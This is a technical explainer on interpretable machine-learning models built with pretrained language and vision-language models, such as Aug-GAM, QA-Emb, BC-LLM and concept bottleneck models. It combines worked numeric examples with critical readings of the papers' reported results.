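As an invented example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the fitted weights are $w = (1.5, -0.5)$, and the intercept is zero. The review is "not bad", and the model uses single words and word pairs.

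| Phrase | Embedding | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| not | (−0.2, 0.5) | −0.55 |
| bad | (−1.0, 0.4) | −1.70 |
| not bad | (2.0, 0.2) | +2.90 |
| Sum | (0.8, 1.1) | +0.65 |

Applying the weights to the summed embedding gives 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.65, which equals the sum of the coefficients. The probability of a positive review is therefore 0.66. If "not awful" never occurred in training but BERT embeds it as (1.8, 0.4), its coefficient is 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.5.

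The +2.90 for "not bad" is easy to misread because any text containing the phrase also contains "not" and "bad". The three coefficients add up to a net effect of +0.65. Each coefficient is exact, but a reader has to add up the overlapping ones.

Rotating the embedding axes changes a linear probe's weights but not the phrase coefficients, because the dot products stay the same, as does the penalty on the squared length of $w$ that Singh and colleagues add to the fit. Rotation also affects decision trees that split on one coordinate of a word embedding at a time. *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (2024) makes these splits readable by first re-expressing the embeddings in terms of 20 representative words.

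BERT's contribution is to tie the coefficients together. For any two phrases $a$ and $b$,

$$|w^\top\phi(a) - w^\top\phi(b)| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\phi(a)-\phi(b)\rVert$$

so phrases with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same coefficient. Evidence about common phrases therefore carries over to rare ones that resemble them. This can also go wrong. If BERT gives "profit rose" and "profit fell" similar embeddings, because they occur in similar sentences, the model can separate them only with a long $w$, which the penalty discourages.

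### Why each phrase goes through BERT alone

BERT is a transformer, a network whose attention layers mix information from all the words in the input. If Singh and colleagues had run whole sentences through it, the vector for a phrase such as "bad" would depend on the rest of the sentence, so the phrase would have no fixed coefficient.

Training can't remove this dependence. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that, trivial cases aside, no choice of weights makes a simple transformer additive over words. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of one vector per word:

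$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

For the inputs "great", "great great" and "great great great", all the $v_j$ are the same vector, so their average and the output stay the same. An additive model would have to add the coefficient of "great" at each repetition. The proof leaves out word positions, which real transformers use, but Leemann and colleagues found experimentally that including them makes no practical difference.

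Aug-GAM lets words interact only within a phrase, so "not bad" can have a coefficient that is not the sum of those for "not" and "bad". It combines phrases only by adding their contributions.

Because each phrase is embedded separately, the classifier also doesn't need BERT after fitting. Singh and colleagues compute the coefficient of every phrase in the training data once and store the results in a dictionary. Making a prediction then only requires looking up coefficients and adding them, which doesn't need a graphics processor. A dictionary of phrases up to three words long is roughly a thousand times smaller than BERT. The heart-disease model, by contrast, has to run its network for every new patient. But a user who deletes BERT loses the ability to score phrases that weren't in the training data, which is one of the method's main attractions.

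### Accuracy on four collections of text

Singh and colleagues tested Aug-GAM on financial news, on two sets of film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes and SST2), and on tweets sorted into six emotions. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly.

| Model | Financial Phrasebank | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of n-grams | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| BERT embeddings of single words | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
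| Aug-GAM, BERT fine-tuned first | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Aug-GAM, BERT as downloaded | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 67.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT on whole texts | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The absolute scores are outdated, since BERT dates from 2018. The comparison with GPT-3, which scored 39.6 on the financial sentences, is also outdated, and it was uneven even then because GPT-3 received no training examples.

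Aug-GAM with fine-tuned embeddings closes between 43% and 60% of the gap between the bag of n-grams and the black box on the first three collections, but only about a tenth of it on the tweets. The version with single words is barely better than counting, so most of the gain comes from longer phrases.

The remaining gap of four to six points matters less for some uses. Singh and colleagues also tested using Aug-GAM for the texts it can classify with high confidence and fine-tuned BERT for the rest. When Aug-GAM classified half of the texts, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on average.

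### The labels do their work twice

For their main results, Singh and colleagues use copies of BERT that had already been fine-tuned on the same task, although they describe the language model as an unmodified, off-the-shelf component. They do keep BERT frozen while they fit $w$. With the original BERT, Aug-GAM beats the bag of n-grams only on Rotten Tomatoes. It ties on SST2, loses slightly on the financial sentences and loses by 22 points on the tweets.

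A likely reason is that ordinary pretraining places phrases near each other when they occur in similar contexts, and "I feel joyful" occurs in much the same contexts as "I feel miserable". Fine-tuning moves them apart along the direction that matters for the labels. The results for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, don't fit this account. Its untuned version did better than the fine-tuned one on three of the four collections, by almost 19 points on the tweets. It would be odd for training on the right task to cause so large a loss, and the tuned and untuned rows may have been partly mixed up.

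If fine-tuning is necessary, Aug-GAM is closer to a readable summary of a black box than to a transparent model with some background knowledge. A network with 110 million weights first learns the task from the labels, and the linear model then records what the network has learned about each phrase. This summary is still useful because it makes its own predictions and a person can inspect every coefficient. However, a project with too few labels to fine-tune BERT may not get the gains in the table.

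The fine-tuned copies were public downloads, and the one for Financial Phrasebank may have been trained on some of the 1,140 sentences that Singh and colleagues used for evaluation. If so, both the 92.8 and the 98.0 are too high.

### Do the coefficients match human judgement?

SST2 comes from a collection in which people rated individual phrases from negative to positive. Singh and colleagues compared these ratings with the coefficients of an Aug-GAM fitted to single words and word pairs. The rank correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary bag of n-grams. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

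They then used the same model to compute coefficients for three-word phrases, which had not been used to fit it. "Not very amusing", for instance, received a negative coefficient. The coefficients reached a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.49 for a bag of n-grams fitted directly to three-word phrases.

The ratings overlap with the training labels, although Singh and colleagues treat them as separate. Most of the 67,349 training items in SST2 are phrases cut from review sentences, with positive or negative labels derived from the same ratings. The bag of n-grams was trained on the same labels, so the comparison between the two models is still fair. The three-word phrases were "unseen" only in the sense that the linear fit did not use any, since the texts used to fine-tune BERT contained many of them.

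### Predicting brain activity from stories

Singh and colleagues also applied Aug-GAM to brain scans of one person who listened to hours of spoken stories. For each of 95,556 voxels (small blocks of the brain), they fitted a model that predicts the activity at each moment from the 20 preceding words, skipping the last four because blood flow lags behind neural activity. They trained the models on 9,461 time points and tested them on 291 from a story not used in training.

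The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.062 for Aug-GAM with ten-word phrases, 0.053 for BERT applied to all 20 words at once, and 0.044 for an older set of word embeddings. The averages are low for every method because most voxels respond little to language. Among the best-predicted 1% of voxels, Aug-GAM reached 0.586 and BERT 0.524.

The brain-data result is probably the best evidence for Aug-GAM without fine-tuning, because Singh and colleagues list no copy of BERT tuned on brain data. It also shows that readable coefficients can suggest hypotheses that an embedding alone would not. In the voxel that Aug-GAM predicted best, the phrases with the largest coefficients expressed questioning or disbelief, such as "are you sure" and "wow I never". This is one voxel picked from 95,556, and Singh and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses for new experiments.

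### What the coefficients leave unexplained

The dictionary shows exactly how much each phrase counts, but not why. "Without resorting" has a positive coefficient on SST2, presumably because reviewers use it for films that avoid gimmicks, but that explanation is the reader's inference. The model contains only a dot product between $w$ and an embedding computed by BERT, whose computation is still opaque. The dictionary also has tens of thousands of entries, too many for anyone to grasp as a whole, though a user can sort it or look up a suspicious phrase.

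The model can't capture interactions between words that are far apart. In "the trailer promised a masterpiece, and the film is anything but", the coefficient of "a masterpiece" is the same as in a rave review. Longer phrases help only when the interacting words are close together. In the brain scans, two voxels responded to speech and seemed to require both a person ("me" or "you") and the verb "says", an interaction that an additive model of phrases handles badly.

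For cases like this, Singh and colleagues built a second model, Aug-Tree. A decision tree runs a series of checks, such as whether a text contains "not good", and the result of each check determines the next, so words can interact at any distance. Aug-Tree finds the best phrase for each split in the usual way, then prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases. It tries these one at a time and drops any that makes the split worse. A split in the finished tree can then check for "not good", "bad" or "poor" without using GPT-3.

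Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the originals. The average ratings were between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. On average, only 0.8 added phrases per split passed the screening. The AUROC of a single tree on two-class versions of the tasks rose from 0.574 to 0.680 on the tweets and from 0.636 to 0.673 on SST2. These gains are real, but the starting point was weak, and all of Singh and colleagues' tree models are less accurate than Aug-GAM.

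Some later methods still use the language model at prediction time. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* builds decision rules from prompts to a language model, and other designs use answers to yes-or-no questions about the text as inputs to a regression. These methods can take account of a whole passage, but nobody can reproduce their predictions from a dictionary.

### Pretrained models that only help with fitting

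Other researchers have also used the pretrained model only for fitting. *NeurCAM* (2024) does this to cluster texts. Its additive model takes word frequencies as inputs and uses embeddings from a pretrained transformer only in the training loss.

For ordinary tables, a pretrained model can produce the whole additive model. *GAMformer* (Mueller, Siems and colleagues, 2024) presents a transformer trained on synthetic tables. It takes a new labelled table and outputs a shape function for every column in one pass, with no fitting in the usual sense. Each shape function is a list of 64 values, one for each range of the input, so predictions again need only look-ups and sums. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer as the first foundation-model approach to GAMs.

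Mueller and colleagues compared GAMformer with the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a leading GAM that builds its curves from small decision trees. On classification tables with up to 2,000 rows, GAMformer had a slightly better average rank than EBM when neither used pairs of inputs. It did worse on California house prices, with a typical error of about $68,200 compared with $58,000 for EBM. It also stops improving when a table is more than about twice the size of those it was trained on. As with Aug-GAM, a reader can see every value in the model but has to trust a large network for the reasons behind them.

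Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, give the pretrained model a much smaller role. Their method, TabDistill, uses it only to propose which inputs an additive model should combine. The choice matters because ten columns already allow 45 pairs and 120 triples, and a GAM stays readable only with a few of them. *TabDistill* by Dissanayake and Dutta (2025) describes an unrelated method of the same name, which produces small neural networks.

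TabDistill first fits TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, to the data. For each row, it hides different combinations of columns, records how TabPFN's prediction changes, and looks for sets of columns whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. It counts how often each set appears across the rows and passes the most frequent sets to EBM. EBM then fits all its curves and interaction terms from the data, without TabPFN.

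Jia and colleagues tested this on 35 regression and 44 classification tables, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten columns. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, including FAST (the standard heuristic for pairs) and RuleFit (which extracts rules from decision trees). A lower average rank is better.

| Task and measure | Interactions allowed | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
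| Regression, absolute error | 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| Regression, absolute error | 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| Classification, AUROC | 1 | 2.80 | 4.05 | 4.91 |
| Classification, AUROC | 6 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 4.16 |

TabDistill's lead is largest when the model can have only one interaction, which is when the model is easiest to read. The choice of method matters less with more interactions, and FAST has the higher AUROC at five and six.

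Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and the difference is small in the one case that Jia and colleagues work through. For prices of used Fiat 500s, the average error was 536 with TabDistill's ten interactions and 540 with FAST's. TabDistill did find a pattern that no pair of inputs could express, in which the price gap between sport and other models depends on both the seller's longitude and latitude. Another of its ten interactions combines four inputs, which seems hard to plot.

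Mistakes by the pretrained model do less damage here than in Aug-GAM, where a poor embedding gives a phrase the wrong coefficient. If TabPFN proposes a poor interaction, it wastes one of the few interaction terms, but EBM can fit that term as nearly flat. The main problem is that TabPFN may miss an interaction, which EBM then can't fit. Jia and colleagues also warn that spurious interactions can carry over and that the search takes a lot of computation on large tables.

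TabDistill may be making its search noisier than necessary, because it examines TabPFN's predictions for the same rows whose labels TabPFN received as input. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* that such predictions are overconfident. They split the data into five parts and predict each part with a model that has only the labels of the other four, a precaution known as cross-fitting. Their student models are boosted trees and neural networks, which are not interpretable, but cross-fitting would also work for TabDistill. It would suit Aug-GAM too, because the labels used to fit $w$ have already shaped the embeddings.

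## Answers to yes-or-no questions as regression inputs

An Aug-GAM dictionary gives each phrase its own coefficient, so "by the lake" and "at the station" have separate entries, and the reader has to notice that both name places. Another design uses questions that can each cover many phrases. A researcher lists yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the text mention a place?", and a language model answers each one for every text. The answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, become the inputs to a regression.

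The answer to each question is a latent predictor with a single coefficient, since an input with only two values doesn't need a fitted curve. The language model processes the whole text before answering, so its answer can depend on interactions between distant words.

### Three questions and five texts

Suppose a volunteer listens to a story in a brain scanner, and a researcher wants to predict the activity of one voxel from what the story is about. (The fragments and numbers are invented.)

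| Fragment | Place? | Dialogue? | Number? | Activity | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| we drove back to the house by the lake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| and she said come into the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| he said it cost ten dollars | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| I was so tired I could barely think | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| twelve of us waited at the station | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.20 |

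Least squares gives

$$\text{activity} = 0.2 + 0.9\,\text{place} - 0.4\,\text{dialogue} + 0.1\,\text{number}$$

so this voxel seems to respond to places and hardly at all to numbers.

If the language model fails to count the station as a place, this one mistake changes the coefficients to 1.21 for place, −0.88 for dialogue and 0.84 for number. The voxel now appears to respond strongly to numbers. The mistake is hard to detect from the fit, because the largest prediction error only grows from 0.10 to 0.16. With thousands of fragments, a single mistake would hardly matter, but regularly missing stations could still distort the coefficients.

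### QA-Emb

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this design QA-Emb, for question-answering embeddings. They applied it to brain scans of three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of stories.

Benara and colleagues generated the questions by giving GPT-4 six prompts. In one they told it to draw on the neuroscience and psychology literature, and in another they showed it sentences from the stories and asked for properties that several of them shared. This produced 674 questions. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered every question about the ten words leading up to each moment of a story. The researchers averaged the two models' answers, so a column can contain fractions where their answers differed.

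To make the fitting manageable, they compressed the roughly 100,000 voxels per person into 100 patterns of activity. They pruned the questions with an elastic net, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They fitted it to all 100 patterns at once, so each question was either kept for all of them or dropped. They then predicted the patterns from the answers to the remaining questions with ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on squared coefficients like the one in the heart-disease model. The inputs also included delayed copies of the answers, to allow for the lag in blood flow.

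On two stories not used for fitting, QA-Emb's predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with measured activity. Benara and colleagues report that this is 26% better than Eng1000, an older readable method with 985 features, each measuring how often words occur near one particular word. It is also 5% better than BERT embeddings and 7% worse than the best embeddings from the larger LLaMA models. The lead over Eng1000 depends on the settings. The 26% figure is based on an Eng1000 score of 0.092, but in another comparison Eng1000 scores 0.097 and QA-Emb 0.114, a lead of 18%.

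### How many questions are needed

For one of the three listeners, a model using 29 questions reached a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for one using all 985 Eng1000 features. A model that could draw on the whole pool of questions reached 0.141 for the same listener, so the correlation was about 13% lower with the 29-question list, which takes a minute to read. Enlarging the pool brought diminishing returns, with the average correlation across the three listeners rising from 0.111 with 376 questions to 0.115 with 518 and 0.116 with 674.

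The 29 questions include near-duplicates, such as one that asks whether the sentence mentions a specific location or place and another that asks whether it references one. These two rank last by average coefficient size, with a little over half the score of the top question. But ridge regression tends to split an effect between nearly identical columns. If the two coefficients have the same sign in most voxels, a single location question might have ranked first.

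*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this duplication by dropping any question that is too similar to a better one. The paper tests question lists of increasing detail on general tasks such as grouping texts and finding relevant documents. Going from 3,462 questions to 13,914 improved the results only slightly and left considerably more answers for a person to read. With a limited number of questions, general ones did better than a random selection of specific ones.

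### Later models of the same brain data

*Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) cut a new pool of 606 questions to 35. The 35-question model reached a correlation of 0.097, 13.9% higher than Eng1000's in the same test. Across eight listeners, it beat LLaMA embeddings by 12.0%. When trained on only five stories, it beat the best alternative by 43.4%.

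A peer reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) accepts that the short list of questions predicts about as well as LLaMA but doubts that it predicts better. The 43.4% gain is a rise in correlation from roughly 0.015 to 0.025. The questions had also been selected on the full training set, so the five-story test drew on data from many more than five stories. LLaMA received only ten words of context, and it still did clearly better for one of the three original listeners. The reviewer proposes a useful control, selecting 35 features from the LLaMA embedding in the same way. If those did equally well on small samples, the advantage would come from having few features rather than readable ones.

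Singh, Antonello and colleagues also checked whether each coefficient reflects the topic of its question. They found a matching topic in the earlier brain-imaging literature for 27 of the questions, and 26 of the 27 coefficient maps correlated positively with the published ones, though the average correlation was only 0.17. They then played one listener new stories in which each paragraph emphasized one question. The coefficients had an average correlation of 0.16 with the measured responses over the whole cortex and 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels. The maps therefore contain information, but a single coefficient is weak evidence about what a brain area does. The reviewer adds that a different set of questions could predict equally well with different coefficients, which is a milder form of the rotation problem of unnamed embeddings because each axis here corresponds to a question.

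*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no answers with ratings from 0 to 6. Four language models rated how strongly each of 65 properties, such as brightness or pleasantness, applied to each word in its context. Over the whole brain, the ratings predicted brain responses about as well as the 35 questions. Contextual embeddings from LLaMA-2 7B predicted them better than the ratings did, which supports the reviewer's doubts about readable features predicting better. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) needs no question list because it takes its features from inside the language model.

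### Searching for the right questions

Pruning can't help if the pool never contained the important question. This is a serious risk in tasks such as predicting which patients will return to hospital, where there are very many possible causes. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces BC-LLM, which searches for questions while fitting the model. BC-LLM is a concept bottleneck model, which first scores named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. Its concepts are typically about five questions, and it predicts with a logistic regression.

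A language model first extracts key phrases from every patient's notes, and the most predictive phrases suggest a starting list of questions. BC-LLM then repeats the following steps:

1. It removes one question from the list.
2. Using a random half of the patients, it finds the key phrases that best predict what the remaining questions miss.
3. The language model sees those phrases, proposes replacement questions and answers them for every patient.
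4. The other half of the patients determines whether a replacement enters the list.

In the simplest version of the last step, the probability of accepting a replacement is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_B \mid y_A, \text{new list})}{p(y_B \mid y_A, \text{old list})}\right\}$$

where $y_A$ are the outcomes in the half used for the proposal and $y_B$ those in the other half. If the new list makes $y_B$ more probable, BC-LLM always accepts it. If the new list makes $y_B$ half as probable, BC-LLM accepts it half the time. Accepting some worse lists is deliberate, because over many rounds each list then turns up about as often as the data support it. The split prevents the language model from proposing a question and confirming it with the same outcomes.

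BC-LLM produces a collection of lists and averages their predictions. The share of lists that contain a question indicates how well the data support it. For patients with heart failure, a history of drug use appeared in 76% of the lists, a complex medical history in 59% and substance dependence in 6%. Substance dependence may still be relevant despite its low share, because the question about drug use can fill the same place in a list. Feng and colleagues therefore display similar questions together. The shares are also coarse, since all ten published values are multiples of one seventeenth and so probably come from only 17 lists.

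Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search settles on the most predictive questions as the data grow, even if the language model's suggestions are biased. However, the search judges each question by the language model's answers, so it can select a question whose answers are wrong but predictive.

In one test, simulated outcomes depended on five known questions, such as whether a note mentions smoking. BC-LLM needed 400 notes to predict as well as a model given those questions. The evidence from real outcomes is weaker. A hospital's existing model for heart-failure readmissions had an AUROC of 0.60, and adding four questions about the clinical notes raised it to 0.64. With 500 test patients, the 95% interval for the new AUROC runs from 0.58 to 0.70, which includes the original 0.60. Feng and colleagues nevertheless call the new model substantially better. Four clinicians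 rated the relevance of the questions at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with at most 2.1 for the features of the other models.

### The cost of asking

The stories in QA-Emb contain about 154,000 ten-word fragments for training, so 674 questions require about 104 million answers from each language model. The 29-question version would need 4.5 million, but choosing those 29 first requires answers to the full set. BC-LLM limits the number of requests by answering only the questions under consideration. With five questions and five rounds, it makes about 25 requests per patient.

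Benara and colleagues also trained a smaller network to produce all 674 answers in one pass. It matched the original answers 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. The 88.5% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answer was yes. If 90% of the answers to a question are no, a network that always outputs no would match 90% of them.

Oda and colleagues save queries by predicting the answers from an ordinary, opaque embedding of the text. Their results were best when they recorded a yes for any predicted probability above 0.3. Many of the recorded yeses were therefore more likely to be no according to the predictor, and Oda and colleagues warn that people may disagree with these answers.

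A language model can also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) raises this objection to designs such as *Rule Forest* (2025), which predicts startup founders' success from a vote over yes-or-no questions. It proposes having the language model write code for the decision instead of answering every question about every founder. Code gives the same result each time, but it works poorly when the question requires understanding prose.

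### Wrong answers and missing ones

Benara and colleagues tested the language models on 54 collections of texts with known answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance on whether a text was about mathematics research. The texts that weren't came from other quantitative fields and were full of equations, and the models answered yes for most of them, in effect answering a looser question than the one on the list.

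Changing the prompt or the language model made little difference to the brain predictions, with average correlations between 0.105 and 0.116. Individual answers may still be unstable, because each prediction combines many answers and their errors can cancel out. A coefficient depends on the answers to one question, so it is less protected from those errors.

Some questions may have no single right answer. Kolling and colleagues had 921 people rate how strongly properties applied to words. Individual raters agreed only weakly, though averages over eight raters were reliable. The language models' ratings reached 75% to 81% of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human ratings, but were about a point too low on average.

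Missing information is a particular problem with clinical notes. In *ClinStructor* (2025), which turns such notes into answers to a fixed list of questions, 40% to 50% of the answers were "N/A". Coding these as "no" would treat a patient who was never asked about drug use the same as one who denied it. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a pipeline for diagnosing appendicitis in children, with a separate step that blanks out implausible values before the prediction. This step would catch a body temperature of 400 degrees but not a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

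### Answers that contain the outcome

When a language model answers questions about a whole clinical note, signs of how ill the patient is can affect its answers to unrelated questions. If the model is more likely to answer yes to "Does the patient live alone?" when the note describes someone very frail, the coefficient for living alone will include part of the effect of frailty. QA-Emb has less of this problem because its language models are given only ten words at a time.

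Probabilities make such leakage easier than plain yes-or-no answers. A note that mentions chronic bronchitis but not smoking might get 0.2 for "Does the patient smoke?", and the regression can use the 0.2 as a sign of lung disease. Feng and colleagues let the language model output a probability when the answer is uncertain, but they do not train it jointly with the regression. Joint training would favor answers that carry hidden information about the outcome.

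Vague questions are also risky. "Complex medical history", which appeared in 59% of the BC-LLM lists, is close to an overall judgement of risk. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) tries to separate facts from such judgements by using two kinds of prompt to summarise health records. With one, the LLM is told to give the risk factors and weigh the evidence. With the other, it is told to give only recorded facts and to avoid phrases such as "increases risk". The factual summary is a safer basis for a readable regression, even if it predicts less well.

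*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that accurate scores can still leak, so checking the answers for accuracy is not enough. To measure leakage, the paper ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values relate to the outcome. It then predicts the outcome from the least related concept and adds the others one at a time in order, once using the true values and once using the model's scores. If the scores predict better than the true values, they must contain extra information. The test requires true values for every concept, but most projects use a language model to avoid collecting them.

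### Recording and guessing

The questions "Does the note mention that the patient lives alone?" and "Does the patient lack social support?" both produce a column of ones and zeros. Anyone can check the first answer against the note, but the second may require a guess about something that nobody recorded.

In *Enhancing Predictive Model Learning via Domain-Knowledge Augmented Latent Feature Mining*, Li, Shi and Ward (2026) make such guesses on purpose. They predict how people will leave a programme offered as an alternative to prison. The data don't record what support each person needed, so a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 infers it from other details. In their example, a single man with a part-time job, a heroin problem and an address in a high-crime area probably needs education, treatment for substance abuse and community service. Adding the inferred needs raised the AUROC of a logistic regression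 from 0.70 to 0.85.

The improvement does not show that the language model's guesses are true, because they are computed from columns the regression already has and contain no new observation of the person. The guesses can help by combining those columns in ways a linear model can't and by adding general knowledge, such as which neighbourhoods are poor. The coefficient on "needs treatment" therefore describes people whose characteristics the language model associates with needing treatment, whether or not they need it.

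Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding people's official risk level and having the language model infer it, so they could check its answers. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 58% for the best conventional model, but that still leaves nearly a quarter of people with the wrong value. A language model's general knowledge can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 50 ZIP codes from memory, only 33 of the descriptions were accurate. An inferred need for treatment that no caseworker assessed is also much harder to dispute than a false entry in a record, which a person can correct by pointing to the facts.

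## Image concepts scored by vision-language models

Researchers can ask the same kind of question about a photograph as about a clinical note. A concept bottleneck model for birds scores attributes such as a hooked beak or a black crown, and a linear layer predicts the species from those scores alone. The name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), in which these models were about as accurate as ordinary black-box networks at recognizing birds and grading arthritis in knee X-rays.

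Those models learned their concepts from human labels, which few image collections have. For CUB, the standard test set of 11,788 bird photographs, annotators checked each photograph for 312 attributes. A vision-language model such as CLIP can replace the annotators. It learned from images paired with text, so it can score how well any image matches any phrase.

### From phrases to scores

A language model usually writes the phrases when prompted for features that would help tell the classes apart. Some are useless. Debole and colleagues, in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that published lists for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, included "loud, rasping voice", which a photograph can't show, and "a trackpad or mouse", which is unrelated to birds.

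CLIP turns the image into a vector $u$ and each phrase into a vector $t_j$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_j = \frac{u^\top t_j}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert t_j\rVert}$$

Each concept's score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the concept's vector, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the image's vector is (0.6, 0.8), "red wing" is (0.8, 0.6) and "long beak" is (1, 0), the scores are 0.96 and 0.60. A sparse linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species, with a penalty during training that pushes most of the weights to zero. A species with a weight of 3 for "red wing" and −1 for "long beak" gets 3 × 0.96 − 0.60 = 2.28.

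The same 2.28 comes from applying the weights (1.4, 1.8) directly to the image embedding. This always works, because each score is a fixed linear function of the (unit-length) embedding. If the rows of a matrix $T$ are the phrase vectors, then

$$w^\top (Tu) = (T^\top w)^\top u$$

so the model is a linear probe whose weights have to be a combination of phrase vectors. With few phrases, this is a real restriction. With as many independent phrases as the embedding has coordinates, it is no restriction at all, and the layer can reproduce any linear probe whatever the phrases mean. Some published versions use up to ten thousand phrases.

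### Where the pretrained model enters

The main designs differ in whether the vision-language model scores every new image or only helps with training.

| Design | Role of the pretrained model | What scores a new image |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | CLIP's similarities are the concept scores | CLIP |
| Post-hoc | Supplies a frozen image embedding; each concept is a direction in it, taken from CLIP's text vectors or learned from a separate labelled image set | The frozen network and the directions |
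| Label-free | CLIP's similarities are training targets for a concept layer | An image network with that layer |
| VLG (vision-language-guided) | Grounding DINO, an object detector, marks which concepts each training image contains and where | An image network with a concept layer trained on those marks |

The post-hoc design is equivalent to LaBo when it uses CLIP's text vectors. The label-free and VLG designs don't need the vision-language model after training, much as Aug-GAM doesn't need BERT. VLG also uses the detector's boxes to discard doubtful detections and to cut out parts of images as extra training examples. Another design finds its concepts with a sparse autoencoder and names them afterwards.

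### A score for "young" that also reveals the outcome

Suppose a model has to tell men from women in photographs, using scores for "young" and "grey hair". (The numbers are invented.)

| Photograph | Truly young | Truly grey-haired | "Young" score | "Grey hair" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young man | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Young woman | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Older man | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Older woman | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

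The true labels can't distinguish the men from the women here, because both groups have the same labels. A cut-off at 0.5 on the "young" score correctly separates the two young people from the two older ones, but each man scores 0.2 higher than the woman of the same age. If the linear layer adds 0.6 times the "grey hair" score to the "young" score, both men get 0.9 and both women get 0.7, so a cut-off at 0.8 separates the men from the women.

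This is leakage, which means the score carries more information about the outcome than the concept's true value does. Anyone who reads the weights will draw the nonsensical conclusion that the model recognizes men by their youth and grey hair.

Leakage also undermines corrections by users, one of the main attractions of a concept bottleneck. A radiologist who sees bone spurs that the model missed can set the bone spur score to 1, and the linear layer recalculates the prediction. But suppose a user sees that the woman in the second photograph is plainly young and raises her "young" score from 0.7 to 1. Her total rises to 1.0, and the model now classifies her as a man because the linear layer had learned to treat a high "young" score as evidence of a man.

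### Correct predictions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues tested how good the concepts are when a vision-language model supplies the labels. They used three data sets with known concept labels and gave every model the same list of concepts:

- Shapes3D has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, such as "blue wall", and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object. There are 48,000 training images.
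- CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, and the task is to predict whether the person is a man or a woman. They used 25,000 training images.
- CUB has 200 bird species and 112 of the original 312 attributes, with 4,800 training images.

They compared three models (LaBo, a label-free model and a VLG model) with an ordinary bottleneck trained on the true concept labels. They also asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model, a yes-or-no question about each concept, and trained a baseline called Naïve on its answers.

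Their leakage measure, LEAK, comes from the test described earlier, which adds concepts one at a time, starting with the one least correlated with the outcome. With the first $\ell$ of the $k$ concepts, the gap is the F1 that the model's scores reach minus the F1 that the true labels reach:

$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{scores}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

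$Z$ is the average amount by which the F1 score with the true labels falls short of 1. Suppose there are three concepts. As they are added, the F1 scores are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90 with the true labels, and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88 with the model's scores. The gaps are 0.30, 0.25 and −0.02, and the last counts as zero. The average gap is 0.183 and $Z$ is 0.333, so LEAK is 0.183/0.333, or 0.55.

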